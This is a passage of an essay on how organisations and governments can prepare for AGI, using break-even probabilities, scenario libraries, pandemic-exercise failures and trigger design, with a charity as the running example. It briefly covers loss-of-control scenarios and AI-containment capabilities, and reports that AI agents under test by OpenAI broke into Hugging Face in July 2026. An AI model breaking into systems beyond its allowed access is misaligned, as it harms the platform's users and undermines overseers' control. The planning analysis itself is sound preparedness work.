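If the trustees used the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast for their two plans, they would put the probability of AGI by 2030 well below 23 per cent and carry on, whereas the AI Futures Project's forecast would lead them to rebuild. They can't resolve the forecasters' disagreement, so it would help to know which of their decisions depend on it.

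### The break-even probability

For each preparation, the trustees need three estimates. *C* is what it costs, *B₁* is its benefit if the scenario happens, and *B₀* is its benefit if the scenario doesn't. If *p* is the probability of the scenario, the expected benefit is *pB₁* + (1 − *p*)*B₀*. The preparation is worth its cost when

*pB₁* + (1 − *p*)*B₀* > *C*

As long as the preparation is more useful in the scenario than outside it, this rearranges to

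*p* > (*C* − *B₀*) / (*B₁* − *B₀*)

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*. Above it, the preparation is worth paying for.

Training the juniors costs £40,000. Suppose it would be worth £500,000 in the scenario, because clients would keep money that a bad appeal would have lost them, and £30,000 otherwise, because somebody could cover for the senior caseworker's holidays and illnesses. The break-even probability is then (40,000 − 30,000) / (500,000 − 30,000), or about 2 per cent. A trustee who puts the scenario at 10 per cent expects a benefit of £77,000, and one who puts it at 50 per cent expects £265,000. Both should vote for the training, because both expect it to be worth more than it costs.

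The service for first-time claimants costs £300,000. If it would also be worth £500,000 in its scenario but nothing otherwise, the break-even probability is 300 / 500, or 60 per cent. The same two trustees should both vote against it, but a colleague who thinks the scenario is 70 per cent likely should vote for it. The trustees have a good reason to argue about the forecast in this case, because the decision depends on it.

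The estimates are guesses, so the staff could check whether changing them changes the decision. If the training were worth only £250,000 in the scenario, its break-even probability would rise to about 5 per cent, and both trustees would still support it. If instead the training cost £80,000, the break-even probability would be 11 per cent, and the trustee at 10 per cent would no longer support it. The staff would therefore learn more by working out what the training costs than by spending another hour estimating when AGI will arrive.

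*p* should be the probability that the whole scenario happens while the preparation is still useful, and it is easy to get wrong. If trained caseworkers usually leave after four years, training them now helps only if the scenario happens within about that time. The service for first-time claimants is needed only if local employers replace their office staff and those people come to the charity. If a trustee thinks AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the relevant period, and that a surge of new claimants has a 40 per cent chance if it does, *p* is 20 per cent.

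The benefit is also easy to overstate. *B₁* should include only the difference the preparation makes. If the charity could borrow a qualified checker from another charity in a crisis, training its own is worth less than £500,000.

The value of one preparation may also depend on another. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 capabilities that governments might need in various AI crises. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI, a response needed up to 12 of these capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so one missing capability could ruin the whole response. Similarly, the charity's trained checkers will have nothing to check if clients haven't agreed to share their records with an AI company. The charity should estimate the cost of the training and the new consent form together, because neither will clear the backlog alone.

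Trustees who accept the same probabilities can still reasonably choose differently. The formula counts a loss that would close the charity as just a large number, but a cautious board might pay more than the formula would justify to avoid it. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about governments and investors, who may weigh security against innovation differently even if they agree on a forecast.

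### Gaps that recur across scenarios

If a preparation's everyday benefit is worth at least as much as the resources it uses, its break-even probability is zero or less, and planners can choose it without a forecast. The budget rule probably qualifies. An action worth taking across many different futures is called *robust* or "no-regret". "No-regret" is a slight overstatement, since even the budget rule takes an hour the trustees could have spent on something else.

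The charity can look for robust actions by comparing its list of gaps across several scenarios:

| Gap | Anyone can buy the agent | Only the benefits office has it | It improves over ten years | Local employers replace office staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for changing the budget | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contact at the benefits office | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second person to check appeals | Yes | No | Yes | No |
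| Service for first-time claimants | No | No | No | Yes |

Mengesha and colleagues propose a much larger version for governments, called *capability-based planning*. Defence and emergency planners already use it. They ask what they must be able to do across a range of crises, and worry less about which crisis is most likely.

The first step is to build a library of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues chose four kinds of AI threat: loss of control, dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind they set three either-or questions in advance, such as whether the harm was intended, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. This makes it harder for planners to fill the library with scenarios they already fear. When the American government drew up 15 national planning scenarios, 12 involved terrorism, and the list of capabilities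 based on them was also weighted toward terrorism.

They then described each capability as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployed AI systems". For each scenario they asked whether the capability would apply, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated how well it would work and how much harm it might do to others, each on a three-point scale. They kept the scales crude because a handful of raters can't produce meaningful finer scores.

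Finally, they applied several decision rules to the same ratings. A government might want capabilities that usually help and rarely backfire, only those that could stop a crisis outright, or those it would need in the worst cases. Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, came near the top under nearly every rule. The exception was the rule that counted only decisive actions, where containing deployed AI systems came first. Containment was decisive in 32 per cent of scenarios and mobilising institutions in 4 per cent, so coordination seems to be useful in almost all scenarios but rarely decisive.

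If most rules do produce the same ranking, a government could start work before agreeing on how much risk to accept. The method is worth copying, but the ranking is too uncertain to guide a budget because it comes from a small pilot. The team rated 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself.

Counting scenarios also involves assumptions about probability. Mengesha and colleagues give every scenario the same weight, which is itself a judgement about what matters. They compared their library with the British government's five AI scenarios for 2030 and found that each of their crises could occur in at least two of the five. But most of the crises fit the Take-Off scenario, in which AI is extremely capable, better than Slow Burn. If the charity imagined three more versions of the £2 agent, the second checker would help in three more scenarios on the list without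 becoming any more useful.

A simple count can also rank a serious gap too low because it appears in few scenarios. The service for first-time claimants appears in only one column, but in that scenario hundreds of people may have no money for food. The trustees might therefore sort the list twice, by how often each gap appears and by how much harm it would do in its worst scenario, and postpone work on gaps that rank low both times.

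### Paying to keep options open

Instead of spending £300,000 now or doing nothing, the trustees could spend £20,000 on designing the service for first-time claimants, agreeing terms with a phone company and finding retired advisers who would come back at short notice. They would spend the other £280,000 only if the surge came. Suppose opening a few weeks late would reduce the benefit by £50,000. The £20,000 would then bring a benefit of £170,000 (£500,000 − £280,000 − £50,000) in the scenario and none outside it. The break-even probability would fall from 60 per cent to about 12 per cent.

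This only works if the money will be available and somebody notices the surge in time. Noticing it in time depends on setting *triggers*, observable events that start a prepared action. The approach also fails for anything the charity can't speed up later. The retired advisers can start in a fortnight, but the juniors still need six months.

Winter and Bullock make this argument for governments in *Radical Optionality*. They think that regulating transformative AI too early may produce bad rules and hold back useful products, but that waiting until the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late. They propose that governments build the capacity to regulate before deciding how much to regulate. Governments would require AI companies to report on their most advanced systems. They would also protect employees who reveal dangers, learn to test models, and write legal definitions that officials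 can update quickly.

Winter and Bullock argue that people who disagree about the risks of AI can support this, since it would cost companies very little. That is plausible for testing skills and secure channels for whistleblowers. But mandatory reporting and testing are already a form of regulation, so a company might reasonably doubt that they are only preparation.

They also argue that if governments take transformative AI seriously, "virtually anything" that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome will be worth doing. This goes too far. When the stakes are enormous, almost any helpful measure will have a tiny break-even probability, so passing the break-even test no longer helps anyone choose between measures. Governments still have to rank them, because they have a limited number of capable officials, and one who spends a year on a marginal measure can't spend it on a better one.

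The charity can often keep its options open cheaply by avoiding long commitments. Its case database is due for renewal, and the supplier offers a discount for a five-year contract. If the agent doesn't work with that database, the charity could be committed to it until 2032. A two-year contract costs more per year, but the trustee who expects AGI in 2028 and the one who expects it in 2050 can probably both accept it.

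### Work to leave for stronger AI

Some gaps will be easier to close after AGI arrives. The staff could spend £4,000 of their time writing a guide for people who have never claimed a benefit. If the guide would be worth £40,000 in the scenario and nothing otherwise, its break-even probability is 10 per cent. But an agent that can write a finished appeal could probably write the guide quickly. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it will produce one just as good in time, the staff's guide is worth £20,000 on average in the scenario, and the break-even probability rises to 20 per cent. If the chance is 90 per cent, the guide is worth £4,000 and the staff shouldn't write it unless they are certain the scenario will happen.

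Researchers who plan for transformative AI face the same question on a much larger scale. If AI is about to make research a hundred times more abundant, writing a paper that nobody needs until afterwards may waste scarce human effort. Researchers could instead focus on decisions that people must make before then.

It is hard to be 90 per cent sure that AI will help in time, though. The best systems may be available only to the companies that built them. AI may become excellent at programming but still have poor judgement on the question at hand. People may also need an answer early so that they can persuade others before acting on it. A 50 per cent chance of help later only halves the value of doing the work now, and the best project of one kind is often more than twice as valuable as the best project of another. The prospect of stronger AI is therefore a reason to do less of this work, but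 it rarely justifies dropping the work entirely.

Preparations that depend on other people usually shouldn't wait. An AI can draft the charity's new consent form in seconds and write a budget rule, but it can't vote for the rule or make 300 clients open their post. It can also advise the director on how to approach the benefits office, but an official who has known the director for three years will answer the phone sooner than a stranger would. The staff can mark every gap on their list that consists mainly of writing or analysis and move those to the bottom, unless the charity would need the result on the first day.

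### What each method does well

Forecasts are better for ranking scenarios. The charity could imagine an AI that replaces its caseworkers, one that replaces its donors' jobs and one that empties its bank account. It can't prepare equally for all three, and using a rough probability for each is better than focusing on the most vivid one. Forecasts also help set the total budget. If the chance of the £2 agent within two years rises from 10 to 60 per cent, the trustees should probably spend more on AI preparations and less on other things, even if their list of gaps stays the same.

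Forecasters can also learn from their mistakes more easily than scenario writers can. Todd had written down numbers and dates, so he could see that his estimates had been too slow. By the end of 2025 he had corrected two errors in his reasoning, and he reports that his later forecasts were more accurate.

But the charity could not learn from any forecast of AGI, however accurate, that it has only one person who can check an appeal. Even if the trustees knew for certain that the £2 agent would go on sale on 29 January 2027, they would still have to imagine the following Monday to find out what they lacked.

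*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) gives larger examples from national security: the attacks of 11 September 2001, the revolutions across the Arab world and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events, but they mostly hadn't planned for the hardest forms those forces could take, and had to improvise. Chorev and Predd conclude that leaders should be ready to adapt whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI's prospects. Because all of these events happened, they can't show how much money and effort it would have taken to prepare for every other possible surprise as well. Forecasts help with that problem by estimating which surprises are more likely.

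The charity can use scenarios to list its gaps, close the ones that cost little without debating when AGI will arrive, and forecast only for expensive decisions whose break-even probability is neither very low nor very high. Perhaps only two or three of its fifteen gaps involve such decisions.

### Combining scenarios and forecasts

In a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Peter Scoblic, who studies strategic foresight, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, proposed combining scenario planning and forecasting more closely through clusters of questions. Planners first write several scenarios for the distant future. For each scenario, they then write a cluster of questions about smaller events that would suggest the world was heading towards it and that forecasters can judge within a year or two. No single question is decisive, but if the answers across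 a whole cluster start to be "yes", planners should take that scenario more seriously.

The charity might write this cluster for its scenario:

- By the end of 2027, will an agent on general sale pass at least 18 of the charity's 20 closed cases?
- Will it cost less than £10 a case?
- Will the benefits office announce that it uses AI to prepare its side of appeals?
- Will the number of new clients with simple cases fall by a fifth?

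Each member of staff gives a probability for every question, and they score the answers later. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25, so anyone who averages more than that over many questions would have done better to say 50 per cent every time. Four questions are too few to identify the charity's best forecaster, but seeing the scores may make an overconfident person less ready to say 95 per cent.

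Another combination is the *conditional forecast*, an estimate of what will happen if something else does. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters supposed that certain scenarios had happened, then predicted how much AI progress would accelerate and how society would change. Such forecasts can help locate the source of a disagreement. Two experts might differ about whether AI will automate AI research but agree about what would follow, or the reverse.

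The institute used the same idea in its May and June 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. For many questions, it asked forecasters to estimate risks under specific scenarios of AI progress. Comparing their answers for faster and slower progress gives a partial estimate of how much risk the extra speed would add, which can't be worked out from a single overall probability of disaster.

Forecasts about scenarios need careful wording. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute attached percentages to written scenarios of slow and rapid progress by 2030. It corrected its report after a reader pointed out that the percentages were predictions of how the panellists would later answer a question about the scenarios, not probabilities of the scenarios themselves. Experts might expect 30 per cent of their colleagues to choose "rapid progress" while giving it a quite different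 chance of happening.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of building a plan around a single best-guess date. If serious forecasters give real weight to both 2028 and 2050, planners should have a scenario for each. They also think decision-makers neglect forecasts partly because they can't tell from a probability alone whether their actions would change it. They suggest asking how different decisions would change the outcome.

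The charity can ask this about its own preparations. If the agent goes on sale, what is the chance of clearing the backlog within three months if the juniors have been trained, and what is it if they haven't? Suppose the staff's answers average 70 per cent and 20 per cent, and clearing the backlog would bring clients £1 million that they are owed. The training then raises the chance of getting that £1 million by 50 percentage points, which is worth £500,000. The trustees used this figure for *B₁*, and they can now see which two estimates to question if they don't believe it.

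## Seeing that the gaps are closed

Suppose the trustees vote to train the two juniors, but six months later the senior caseworker is still the only person who can check an appeal. She was waiting for somebody to take over part of her caseload, the director thought she had started training the juniors, and the treasurer never moved the £40,000. Exercises often fail because people find a gap, agree that it matters and then don't close it. The best records of this failure come from governments' preparations for pandemics.

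### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people from British government departments, the health service, local emergency forums and prisons spent three days practising their response to an imaginary influenza pandemic. The exercise, called Cygnus, began in the seventh week of an outbreak affecting up to half the population and causing 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. It produced 22 detailed lessons and the conclusion that the country's plans and capabilities weren't sufficient for a severe pandemic. For example, hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which had little spare capacity.

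*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describes what happened after the exercise. In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed pandemic flu but didn't mention the exercise's main conclusion. They agreed that officials should plan for several kinds of pandemic, look at more radical ways to slow transmission, and consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, but a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board left all three out of its work plan.

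The board was supposed to finish by early 2018. In August 2017 a senior official warned that it lacked resources, and the following April ministers told colleagues to expect another update in early 2019. Then the government moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. The board didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and its next meeting was on 23 January 2020. The committee of ministers that had asked for the board never met after February 2017. In June 2020, several months into the Covid-19 pandemic, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

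Hallett concludes that the board would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer. Two former ministers told the inquiry that Yellowhammer had helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 people it could redeploy and had learned more about its supply chains. The board finished some of its work, including a draft emergency bill, but not its planning for extra capacity in health and social care.

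Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. A board that doesn't meet may be worse than no board, since it stops people from asking who is doing the work.

Finishing all 22 lessons would still have left large gaps. Hallett found that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Cygnus covered only influenza, and its scenario began too late in the outbreak for anyone to practise stopping the virus. No British exercise before 2020 tested mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Officials had started to study how East Asian countries used quarantine, but the health department put that work on hold. When Covid-19 arrived, the government had to build a large testing and tracing system from scratch.

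These are separate failures. The charity could close every gap that the £2 agent reveals and still be unprepared when local employers replace their office staff. It could also imagine ten excellent scenarios and never train a second checker.

### Crimson Contagion

Crimson Contagion, an American exercise held in August 2019, simulated tourists spreading a new influenza virus from China. According to HuffPost, officials in the scenario declared a pandemic 47 days after the first outbreak, by which time they expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

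The findings matched much of what went wrong a few months later. In the exercise, federal agencies didn't know who was in charge, states didn't know how to ask for supplies, and there might not have been enough protective equipment and ventilators to meet demand. The *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), from the Department of Health and Human Services, which led the exercise, is dated January 2020. Cases began to appear in the United States late that month.

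HuffPost, drawing on *The New York Times*, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. Officials had a reasonable excuse, because five months is too short to rewrite federal law or build factories. They told Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that they had to respond to Covid-19 before they could act on the findings.

The excuse is weaker for the ten years before that. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) counted 74 exercises that federal agencies held together on biological threats from 2009 to 2019. In a sample of 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks, the most common problems were coordinating the response and managing information, and they recurred throughout the decade. Agencies didn't routinely review the results together, so nobody was responsible for noticing the pattern. For some exercises, the agencies had written no report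 or couldn't find one. In 2009 GAO had recommended that agencies regularly review their assessments of animal-borne disease outbreaks for common problems, but it eventually closed that recommendation as "not implemented".

The exercises also had gaps. GAO found 28 exercises with reports that listed the capabilities tested, and none of those reports listed supply chain security. Officials from one state said nobody had practised for a long emergency with high unemployment.

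### An owner, a deadline, a budget and a second test

The charity can match each cause of inaction with a remedy:

| What went wrong | Example | What the charity can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular was responsible | Officials from two departments shared the chair of the British board | Give each gap to one named person, and have a trustee ask about it |
| The deadline moved | Early 2018 became 2019 | Let only the trustees move a deadline, and record their reason |
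| The work had no resources | A senior official warned about this in August 2017 | Put money and staff hours in the budget |
| Urgent work took over | Yellowhammer | Set a restart date whenever somebody pauses the work |
| A report counted as progress | British exercises from 2003 to 2016 kept finding the same gaps | Decide in advance what would prove that the gap is closed, and test it |

The casework manager could be the owner for the second checker. The senior caseworker can't be, because she would have to take time from her own cases and has no authority to reassign them. The budget has to include her hours as well as the juniors'. The deadline is the end of June, and the treasurer asks about progress at each trustees' meeting.

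The juniors' work is a better test of whether the gap is closed than a note saying "juniors trained", since someone can attend a course and learn little. One way to test them is to give each junior ten appeals, with mistakes planted in three, while the senior caseworker is on holiday, and see what they catch. The budget rule needs a test too. On an ordinary day, the facilitator could ask the director and the treasurer to move £500 by five o'clock, in case there is an obstacle such as the bank still having the previous treasurer's signature.

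Hallett recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with the findings published within three months and an action plan within six. The plan should name the body responsible for each step. Publication lets outsiders complain about delays. The association representing English and Welsh councils obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, because of somebody else's legal action. A charity with twelve staff can send its list to every trustee the morning after its exercise.

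Regular exercises don't close gaps by themselves, as the 74 American ones show. The second exercise should start by testing the repair made after the first. If the charity runs the £2 agent scenario again, the facilitator should ask the juniors to check an appeal before introducing a new problem.

### Lead time and warning time

For some gaps, the trustees may not want to pay for a preparation until they see signs that they will need it, so they can choose in advance a trigger for starting the work. Waiting is safe only if the *warning time*, from the trigger until the charity needs the preparation, is longer than the lead time, from the decision to start until the preparation is ready.

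Suppose the charity's case database can't exchange files with the agent. Replacing it would take nine months: two to choose a supplier, three to end the current contract and four to move the records. The trustees decide not to start until an agent on general sale passes 16 of their 20 closed cases. The staff guess that a really good agent would follow about three months later. If both estimates are right, the new database will be ready about six months after that agent arrives.

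The trustees have several ways out:

- They can start now.
- They can choose an earlier trigger that gives at least nine months' warning.
- They can do the first five months' work now, which leaves four, and find a way to move the records a month faster.
- They can accept six months of copying files by hand, if they have worked out who would do it.

Three months of warning may also shrink before anyone uses it. If the staff test agents once a quarter, they could notice the trigger almost three months late, and if the trustees also meet once a quarter, the decision could take another three. So waiting is safe only when

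warning time > time to notice + time to decide + lead time

Monthly testing shortens the time to notice. If the trustees vote today to let the director sign the contract when the trigger occurs, the time to decide falls to a few days.

Governments often have much longer lead times. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can base jobs policies on measured effects on employment, but need to prepare the means of responding before those effects appear. Better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs take years of legislation and administration. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* likewise finds, from across RAND's work on AGI, that people have to develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives.

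### Where RAND's two triggers stand

Sarma and colleagues want governments to watch for AI completing multiweek software projects and for the automation of more than half of AI research. Either development is a trigger for revising any plan that assumes AGI is far away.

By METR's estimates, updated on 20 November 2026, AI hasn't quite reached the software trigger. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If that continues, AI will reach two-week tasks around March 2027.

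Evidence from inside AI companies puts the trigger further away. In November, OpenAI published measurements of how agents performed in its own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed without help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a trained model. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such figures with estimates extrapolated from METR's tests. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI saw in practice and 41 times those Google saw. Real work is messier than a test, so a government concerned with ordinary office work should give the companies' figures more weight. But METR's tests are probably a better guide to what AI can do on well-defined tasks.

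It is harder to tell whether the research trigger has been met, because the best evidence doesn't measure it directly. METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was making progress, and Sarma and colleagues asked what share of the research AI does. A simple calculation connects the two measures. If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1 / (1 − *s*) times as fast, so automating half of it would double the speed.

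METR's central estimate of the speed-up was about double, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives its range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. On the same calculation, that would mean AI does from 23 to 67 per cent of the work. The calculation also credits AI with the whole speed-up, though METR attributes only most of it to AI. AI might help people do every task faster without taking over any, or automate most tasks while a shortage of computing power holds up the research. So the speed-up alone isn't enough to tell whether AI does half of the research.

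In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's account, people still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to release a system. METR found that models had weak judgement. When it asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

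Sarma and colleagues intended the two triggers as reasons to review a plan, and a review takes little effort, so a government doesn't need to settle exactly whether AI has passed either one. One trigger may be only months away and the other may already have happened, so a government whose plans assume that AGI will come in the 2040s should review them now.

Preparations with long lead times may already be late. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, it grows almost sixfold in nine months. An official who needs nine months to prepare for AI that can do two-week software projects (about 80 hours of work) should have started when AI could do 14-hour tasks, a length it passed during 2026. If progress became twice as fast, starting at that point would leave only four and a half months to prepare.

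### Triggers that are hard to argue away

An Anthropic threshold shows how much room for argument a trigger can leave. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under the company's safety policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions are met. Anthropic must observe or expect its AI's overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automated research, and not just more computing power, is the cause.

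In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in its assessment, wrote on 6 November that the company seemed to have met it already. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for its newest model that the model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company told investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements can both be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's overall direction.

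Anthropic let outsiders check its reading. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The public can't fully judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

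Even when everyone is honest, a measurement can be too uncertain to show whether a trigger has been reached. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes an estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a government had set its trigger at 40 hours, an official who wanted to act and one who wanted to wait could both have cited this result. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

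The charity can write its trigger so that there is less to argue about:

> On the first Monday of each month, the casework manager gives the twenty closed cases to the best AI agent on the market. If the senior caseworker would send at least 16 of its appeals unchanged, the director orders the new database by Friday. If nobody has run the test by the 15th, the treasurer tells the director to place the order anyway.

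The last sentence matters most because people usually ignore a trigger by not checking it, and here not checking has the same result as checking and finding that the agent has passed. The trigger also assigns the test, the decision and the check to different people, so the director, who may not want to spend the money, doesn't mark the appeals.

The trigger is set at 16 out of 20 to allow for luck. An agent that gets nine out of ten appeals right on average would score 18 or more only about two-thirds of the time, but it would score at least 16 about 96 per cent of the time. An agent that gets only 70 per cent right would also set off the trigger in about a quarter of tests, so the trustees should attach it to an action that would do little harm if taken too early.

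Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that automatically start a strategic response. AI has passed professional exams and quickly outgrown tests that researchers meant to last for years, yet policy never changed dramatically after any one of these events. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance at the time, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. This is a strong argument against a law that shuts down data centres when a test score reaches a certain number, but a much weaker one against a trigger for ordering a database. For expensive or irreversible actions, the trigger can require a meeting within a week and a written explanation from anyone who wants to do nothing.

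### Agility plans

No government can write a trigger for everything AI might do. Some people therefore propose that governments write *agility plans*, which set out how they will change their response to AI risks as quickly as the risks change. Officials would use the current rate of AI progress to work out how fast they need to be able to respond. They would publish the plan, put one named person in charge, and regularly review whether it was working. They would also have a way to bring a review forward in an emergency. The people running the plan would need enough independence to admit that things were going badly.

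A plan of this kind could be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly, but its supporters acknowledge several problems. A government that tries to be agile may just lurch from one policy to another. One that copies another country's plan may miss most of the benefit, which comes from officials thinking the problem through. If AGI is very close, the plan may come too late to help. People who already want a specific policy, such as a pause in AI development, may see the plan as a distraction or an excuse for delay.

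The British pandemic board had a work plan, senior officials in charge and ministers to report to, and it still stopped meeting for a year. Hallett describes a system that created processes for solving problems instead of solving them. An agility plan could easily become another such process unless it requires officials to do something by a certain date, such as changing one real rule within a month as a rehearsal.

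### If-then plans

The charity's trigger has the form "if this happens, I will do that". Psychologists call such a plan an *implementation intention* when one person makes it for a personal goal. For example, someone whose goal is to exercise more might plan, "If it is Monday and I have finished work, I will go straight to the pool." The specific cue is meant to make the moment easier to notice and the action easier to start.

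In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of if-then plans. The average effect on whether people achieved their goals was 0.65 standard deviations, so a typical person with a plan did better than about 74 per cent of people without one. A 2024 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues covered 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The plans worked better when people used the if-then form, cared strongly about the goal and rehearsed the plan.

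This is good evidence for giving each of the charity's owners their own plan. The casework manager could write, "If it is the first Monday of the month, I will run the twenty cases before I open my email." A date is a better cue than "when AI gets good enough", which never happens at a particular moment.

The evidence applies less well to an organisation. In most of these studies, one person forms the plan, notices the cue and acts. At the charity, the trustees make the plan, the casework manager sees the result and the director spends the money. Any of them can leave, disagree or be busy with something that seems more urgent. An if-then plan can help someone remember to act, but the board may still lack the staff to carry it out.

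A 2015 study by J. Lukas Thürmer, Frank Wieber and Gollwitzer offers some evidence that if-then plans help small groups. The researchers gave groups a decision in which the best option was hard to see because each member knew different facts. Groups that only intended to reconsider the options they had rejected rarely found it. Groups that also made an if-then plan about when to do so found it more often. But these groups sat in one room and used their plans almost immediately, whereas the charity may not need its plan for years, and the people who wrote it may have left by then.

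### Who was ready in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was an unannounced test of whether many organisations had a plan, even though it wasn't the arrival of AGI.

Some readers seem to have found Kasten's runbook memo useful, judging by what they told him. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because people who found the advice useful had more reason to write to him than people who didn't, and nobody has compared them with similar groups that had no plan.

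An organisation can learn more from its own records of when its staff first heard about the break-in, who made the first decision and how long that took. It can then compare these with any plan it already had. Being ready means different things for different organisations. A policy group might have needed a draft bill and the phone number of a legislator's aide. A company that had downloaded models from Hugging Face needed a list of them and someone with the authority to take them offline.

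Even if the charity thought the incident had nothing to do with it, it could ask its database supplier whether any of the supplier's software relied on models from Hugging Face, and note how many days the answer takes. If nobody at the charity knows whom to ask, that is another gap that needs an owner and a date.

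## A worked example for an organisation

Kasten wrote his runbook memo for people who already work on AI. In August 2026 Chris Conrad, a grantmaker who funds alternatives to meat, applied the idea to funders who don't work on AI. He argued in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (2026) that these funders were still choosing grants as if AGI would leave their fields unchanged. He was writing for effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways of doing good and support global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety.

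Conrad thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance that AGI or transformative AI would arrive within one to six years. He admitted he had written quickly and was about 70 per cent confident in some version of his argument. In his view, funders were preparing best for one consequence of AI progress, the large donations they hoped for once Anthropic went public. Some had raised their spending early to make the later increase less abrupt, but few had asked how AGI would affect the problems they were trying to solve.

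He gave an example from his own field. If AI greatly speeds up research on cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells, the main obstacle may become getting permission to sell it rather than the science. A funder who expects this has a reason to pay for more work on food regulation now.

Conrad also pointed to funders of global health and climate work who hadn't prepared for a second Trump presidency, though the odds of one were roughly even. They then lost USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and most of the country's main climate law. An election is much easier to plan for than AGI, since everyone knows the date and the likely winners, so funders who didn't prepare for one are unlikely to be ready for AGI without planning for it.

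One reader found it strange that someone could become so confident that AGI was near without reconsidering whether to work on AI instead. Conrad agreed and had been thinking about this for months. He still expected few grantmakers to switch, because they know their present fields well and AI funders can hire people with years of experience in AI. He conceded that his advice might be another form of denial. A second reader replied that someone who would make a poor AI grantmaker might find other useful work on AI, and that raising money for another cause could divert funds from AI safety.

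The readers had found that if a funder asks only what its current programme would lack, it can't discover that AGI would leave the programme without a purpose. A funder can estimate the cost of both leaving a field and rewording a grant agreement, but leaving costs far more, so it takes a higher probability of AGI to justify.

### Advice to companies

AI companies have the most obvious reason to plan for AGI. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommended that they use scenario analysis and other techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. Koessler and Schuett added that companies need procedures to make sure the results affect decisions.

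In 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, asked for something more specific. He imagined an AI company telling him that it fully expected to build AGI by 2027 and would carry out his plan if it caused no more than a three-month delay. He wanted to have a good answer, and thought the existing lists of suggestions, including Karnofsky's nearcast, fell far short. He asked AI companies to publish detailed plans, leaving out any secrets, so that governments, academics and the public could criticise and improve them. He thought the companies' published safety policies were a good start but too vague.

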